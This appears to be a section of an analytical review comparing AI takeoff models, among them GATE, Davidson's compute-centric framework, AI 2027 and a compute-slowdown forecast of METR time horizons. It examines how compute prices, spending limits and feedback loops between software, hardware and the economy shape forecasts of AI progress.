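In its GATE model, Epoch AI set compute investment at the start of 2025 at \$200 billion a year, because the major AI companies had spent around \$50 billion a quarter in 2024. It considered \$50 billion to \$800 billion plausible. Epoch AI later reported that AI capital spending was approaching \$1 trillion a year by 2026, about five times the starting value and above the top of the range. This doesn't refute the model, since spending in GATE can rise after the first year. The totals may also differ in whether they include buildings and chips that do no AI work.

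The compute that the money bought is a better test. GATE's default for the compute available to run AI at the start of 2025 is $10^{28}$ operations a year. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar of hardware provides about $10^{18}$ operations a year, based on an H100 price of \$30,000, so this stock would be worth about \$10 billion. If this is the whole starting stock, \$200 billion of spending buys compute worth \$12.8 billion. The stock then grows about 2.7-fold a year after depreciation, close to the tripling that Epoch AI estimates for 2025.

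But the agreement seems to come from two errors that cancel out. *GATE* cites estimates of $10^{29}$ and $3 \times 10^{29}$ operations a year for all suitable hardware, which Epoch AI cut to $10^{28}$ because much of that hardware was probably not available for AI. Epoch's later count of chip sales implies that AI chips equivalent to nearly 7 million H100s existed at the start of 2025. At \$30,000 each, they would be worth about \$200 billion, 20 times GATE's starting stock. With the larger stock, \$200 billion a year would increase compute by 7 percent after depreciation. Tripling it in a year would require spending at a rate of about \$2.6 trillion a year from the start, even if no chips wore out, which is far more than companies spent in 2025.

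The default adjustment costs were probably too steep for 2025. Their two-year timescale is based on how long factories take to build, but AI companies expanded mostly by taking wafers from other products. Once they can't divert any more wafers, perhaps around 2028, steep costs will be more realistic.

### Spending that follows a rule

GATE's link between compute and automation comes from an earlier model, Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Davidson starts from the effective compute (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) needed to train an AI that can do every task. His median estimate is $10^{36}$ operations. The "FLOP gap" is the distance between that amount and the smaller amount at which AI starts to affect the economy noticeably. A wider gap means a slower takeoff, because effective compute has to grow more to cross it.

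In Davidson's model, spending on chips grows at preset rates, and investors do not weigh costs against benefits. The rates rise once AI is impressive enough for investors to notice, and spending is capped at a set share of world output. The rates and the cap stand in for the difficulty of expanding chip production. A sudden improvement in AI can therefore make spending grow faster, but the larger orders do not raise chip prices.

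An example with invented numbers shows how much this might matter. Suppose the gap is 10,000-fold, and each year spending doubles, chips provide 1.3 times as much compute per dollar, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 7.8-fold a year and crosses the gap in about four and a half years. If chip prices rise so that doubling spending buys only 1.4 times as many chips, effective compute grows 5.5-fold a year and crosses the gap in about five and a half years. The higher prices delay takeoff by about a year but don't prevent it, because algorithms contribute more of the growth than spending does.

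*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues of the AI Futures Project, also sets the path of compute in advance. Its compute forecast has the world's stock growing from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.3-fold a year. So far, the forecast looks somewhat too low. Epoch AI's count had reached 20 million by the end of 2025, and the illustrative projection in the discussion of chip supply reaches 137 million by the end of 2027. The difference matters little for the scenario's main claim, because most of the acceleration it describes comes from software. When AI systems take over research in the scenario, they make better use of the chips already planned.

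The AI Futures Project's later model works similarly. Users specify how human labour and the compute for training, experiments and running AI researchers change over time, and the model calculates how fast software improves. In the model, better AI speeds up research but doesn't affect the amount of compute or its price. This is a reasonable simplification for a one-year takeoff, because the chips available in that year already exist or are on order. For a five-year takeoff, it leaves out both the extra chips that revenue from successful AI would pay for and the higher prices that would limit those purchases.

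### Loops between software, hardware and the economy

Davidson and colleagues connect the technological and economic feedback loops in NBER Working Paper 35155 (2026). In their model, automated research in one part of the economy makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if these loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues uses the paper's general rule for acceleration.

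The abstract describes a simple simulation, based on recent trends in AI progress, in which fully automating software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. A singularity is the point at which the model's output becomes infinite. In reality, physical limits would constrain growth long before then.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why automating just 5 percent of other research can matter. Suppose that a sustained 1 percent increase in software research eventually makes software 0.6 percent better, and that AI does all of this research. Suppose also that a sustained 1 percent increase in chip research eventually makes chips 5 percent better, close to the 5.2 percent that Davidson (2023) estimated from graphics chips sold between 2006 and 2022, but that AI does only 5 percent of this research. If better software or chips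 raise the amount of AI labour by 1 percent, software then improves by 0.6 percent and chips by 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent. Both improvements add to AI labour, so together they raise it by a further 0.85 percent. Automating 5 percent of chip research thus adds about 40 percent as much as fully automating software research, because chip research has much higher returns.

Without the economy, the total is 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85, which is still below the threshold of 1. If 1 percent more AI labour also raises the budget for compute by 0.3 percent, and the price of compute stays constant, the total rises to 1.15 and growth accelerates. But if 1 percent more spending buys only 0.37 percent more compute, as in GATE when new compute equals the stock, the economy's contribution falls from 0.3 to 0.11. The total is then 0.96, and growth gradually slows.

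So the price of compute can determine whether a combination of loops is explosive, even when most of the combination's strength comes from research. This only happens near the threshold, however. If the software loop were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the software and chip loops would already add up to 1.05 without any extra spending.

The six-year result, unlike the threshold, also depends on how long improvements take to come into use, and better chips take far longer than better algorithms. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. But even if AI quickly learns to do the remaining tasks, that may be of little help when factories have no spare capacity to produce a finished chip design.

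### What slower compute growth would delay

The opposite approach is to assume that compute drives all AI progress and estimate what happens when compute growth slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies this approach to METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew exponentially.

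Their model has two parts. The time horizon $h$ depends on training compute $T$ multiplied by algorithmic efficiency $A$. Efficiency improves according to the Jones equation from the discussion of the core loop, except that experimental compute takes the place of research labour. If compute grows steadily for long enough, efficiency grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as experimental compute. With training and experimental compute both growing at the rate $g$, the horizon's growth rate is

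$$g_h = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g,$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent. The first term in the brackets represents larger training runs, and the second represents the better algorithms that more experiments produce. If the exponential growth rate of compute halves, for instance from fourfold to twofold a year, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

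This requires $\gamma$ to be constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. A single value of $\gamma$ explained 91 percent of the variation in time horizon within the families, or 95 percent once they corrected for how well each model's size suited its training data. The relation held over about four powers of ten, though the gains seemed to level off somewhat at the top. They inferred most of the models' time horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them.

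For the forecast, they used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information. These imply that growth continues at about the historical rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. The results are:

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50 percent reliability | About 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50 percent reliability | About 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
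| One-month tasks at 80 percent reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because AI reaches the easier ones before compute growth slows. If returns to training compute are already diminishing, as the levelling off might suggest, the delay for one-week tasks increases from two years to seven. Because a slight change in one curve alters the forecast this much, the forecast is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

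The forecast also excludes a strong software loop by assumption. In its model, only experimental compute produces better algorithms, so even a thousandfold increase in AI researchers would not speed up progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable. They also tried adding human researchers, whose number grew 1.6-fold a year, and found that halving compute growth then slowed the horizon's growth by 45 percent instead of 50. But this variation still leaves out AI researchers, whose number could grow explosively.

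In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, METR expected limits on compute to slow the horizon's growth somewhat, with extra investment in algorithms making up part of the loss. It also expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the remaining time to one-month tasks. Horizons may already be close to tens of hours. In 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

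Developments since the forecast also cast doubt on strict proportionality. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) put the recent doubling time of METR's 80 percent horizon at 4.2 months. If the horizon grows about as fast as compute, as it did at OpenAI up to 2025, a seven-month doubling time corresponds to compute growing 3.3-fold a year, and a 4.2-month doubling time to more than sevenfold. OpenAI's research compute grew only about 2.7-fold in 2025. The comparison is loose, because the best horizons came from several companies and use different reliability levels. Still, something besides the amount of compute seems to have contributed to the horizon's growth, such as better training methods or AI's help with research.

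The delays would be longer if compute stopped getting cheaper. Whitfill and colleagues convert OpenAI's projected spending into compute by assuming that the amount a dollar buys keeps growing at its average rate from 2018 to 2025. Suppose that spending doubles in a year and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute. Compute then grows 2.6-fold. If a shortage keeps the price from falling, compute only doubles, and a horizon that would have doubled in eight months takes 11 months to double. Laboratories that rented chips at the going rate in 2026 fared worse than this, because a dollar bought less compute than it had the year before.

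### When spending reaches the size of the economy

World output, roughly \$120 trillion a year, limits spending on compute. If AI capital spending starts at \$1 trillion in 2026 and doubles every year, it passes 10 percent of today's output in 2030 and exceeds all of it in 2033. GATE includes this limit by requiring that consumption and all investment together not exceed output. The ceilings in Davidson's 2023 model serve the same purpose.

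Once compute spending stops rising as a share of the economy, it can grow only as fast as the economy does. If output grows by 3 percent a year and chips provide 1.3 times as much compute per dollar each year, purchases of computing power grow by about 34 percent a year. That is far below the 2.5-fold growth in capacity additions since 2024. Spending could keep doubling every year after that point only if AI made the whole economy double every year.

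Higher prices reduce the amount of compute the world can buy before it reaches the limit. Raising spending from \$1 trillion to \$12 trillion a year buys 12 times as much compute if prices and technology stay constant. With the supply elasticity of 1.5 over four years from the earlier example, it buys only about 4.4 times as much, because prices rise.

How strict this limit is depends on how much of the spending is profit. If half of the \$12 trillion were profit for chipmakers and chip owners, compute would use up only \$6 trillion of goods and labour, and the owners could lend the profit back to AI companies. The buyers would still have to raise the full \$12 trillion first. The world saves roughly a quarter of its output, about \$30 trillion a year, so they would need 40 percent of the world's savings. Lenders would want convincing evidence of future revenue well before spending reached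 that level, so finance is likely to slow the investment loop years before the physical size of the economy does.

The software loop does not face this limit directly, because it needs no extra chips. The limit therefore matters most if the software loop is too weak to accelerate on its own. Progress then needs ever more money until AI has raised economic output enough to supply it.

### The models side by side

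| Model | Where compute comes from | Does its price respond to demand? | Do costs fall with output? | Takeoff result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | A planner chooses how much to add | No market price, but faster expansion costs more per unit | No, but paid research improves chips | Varies with the user's inputs |
| Davidson (2023) | Spending follows set growth rates and ceilings | No | No, but research improves chips | Faster if the FLOP gap is narrow |
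| *AI 2027* | A forecast path | No | No | Superintelligence around the end of 2027, mainly through software |
| AI Futures Project's later model | Paths set by the user | No | No | Depends on the returns to software research |
| Davidson and colleagues (2026) | Higher output pays for more research | Not part of the condition for explosive growth | Through research, not through experience of production | Singularity within six years in one simulation |
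| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's spending projections | No | No, compute per dollar follows its past trend | One-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029 |
| Cunningham and colleagues' calibration | A fixed stock | No | No | Software loop below the threshold on the main inputs |

None of these models has both a price that rises with demand and a cost that falls as factories gain experience. Over the next few years, leaving out the rising price matters more, because factories gain that experience by producing more, and they can't expand production quickly.

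Leaving out prices does not bias all of the results in the same direction. The compute-slowdown forecast would show longer delays if the same spending bought less compute. In Davidson's 2023 model, a price response would make the gap take longer to cross, and in the 2026 paper it would weaken the economic loop but not the technological ones. The fast takeoff in *AI 2027* depends much less on prices, as long as the leading laboratory keeps the chips the scenario assigns it. Its weak point is the assumption that these chips are enough for the experiments, which could fail if a rising price drew compute away to customers.

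GATE's results already include a penalty for growing fast, so they depend on its size instead.
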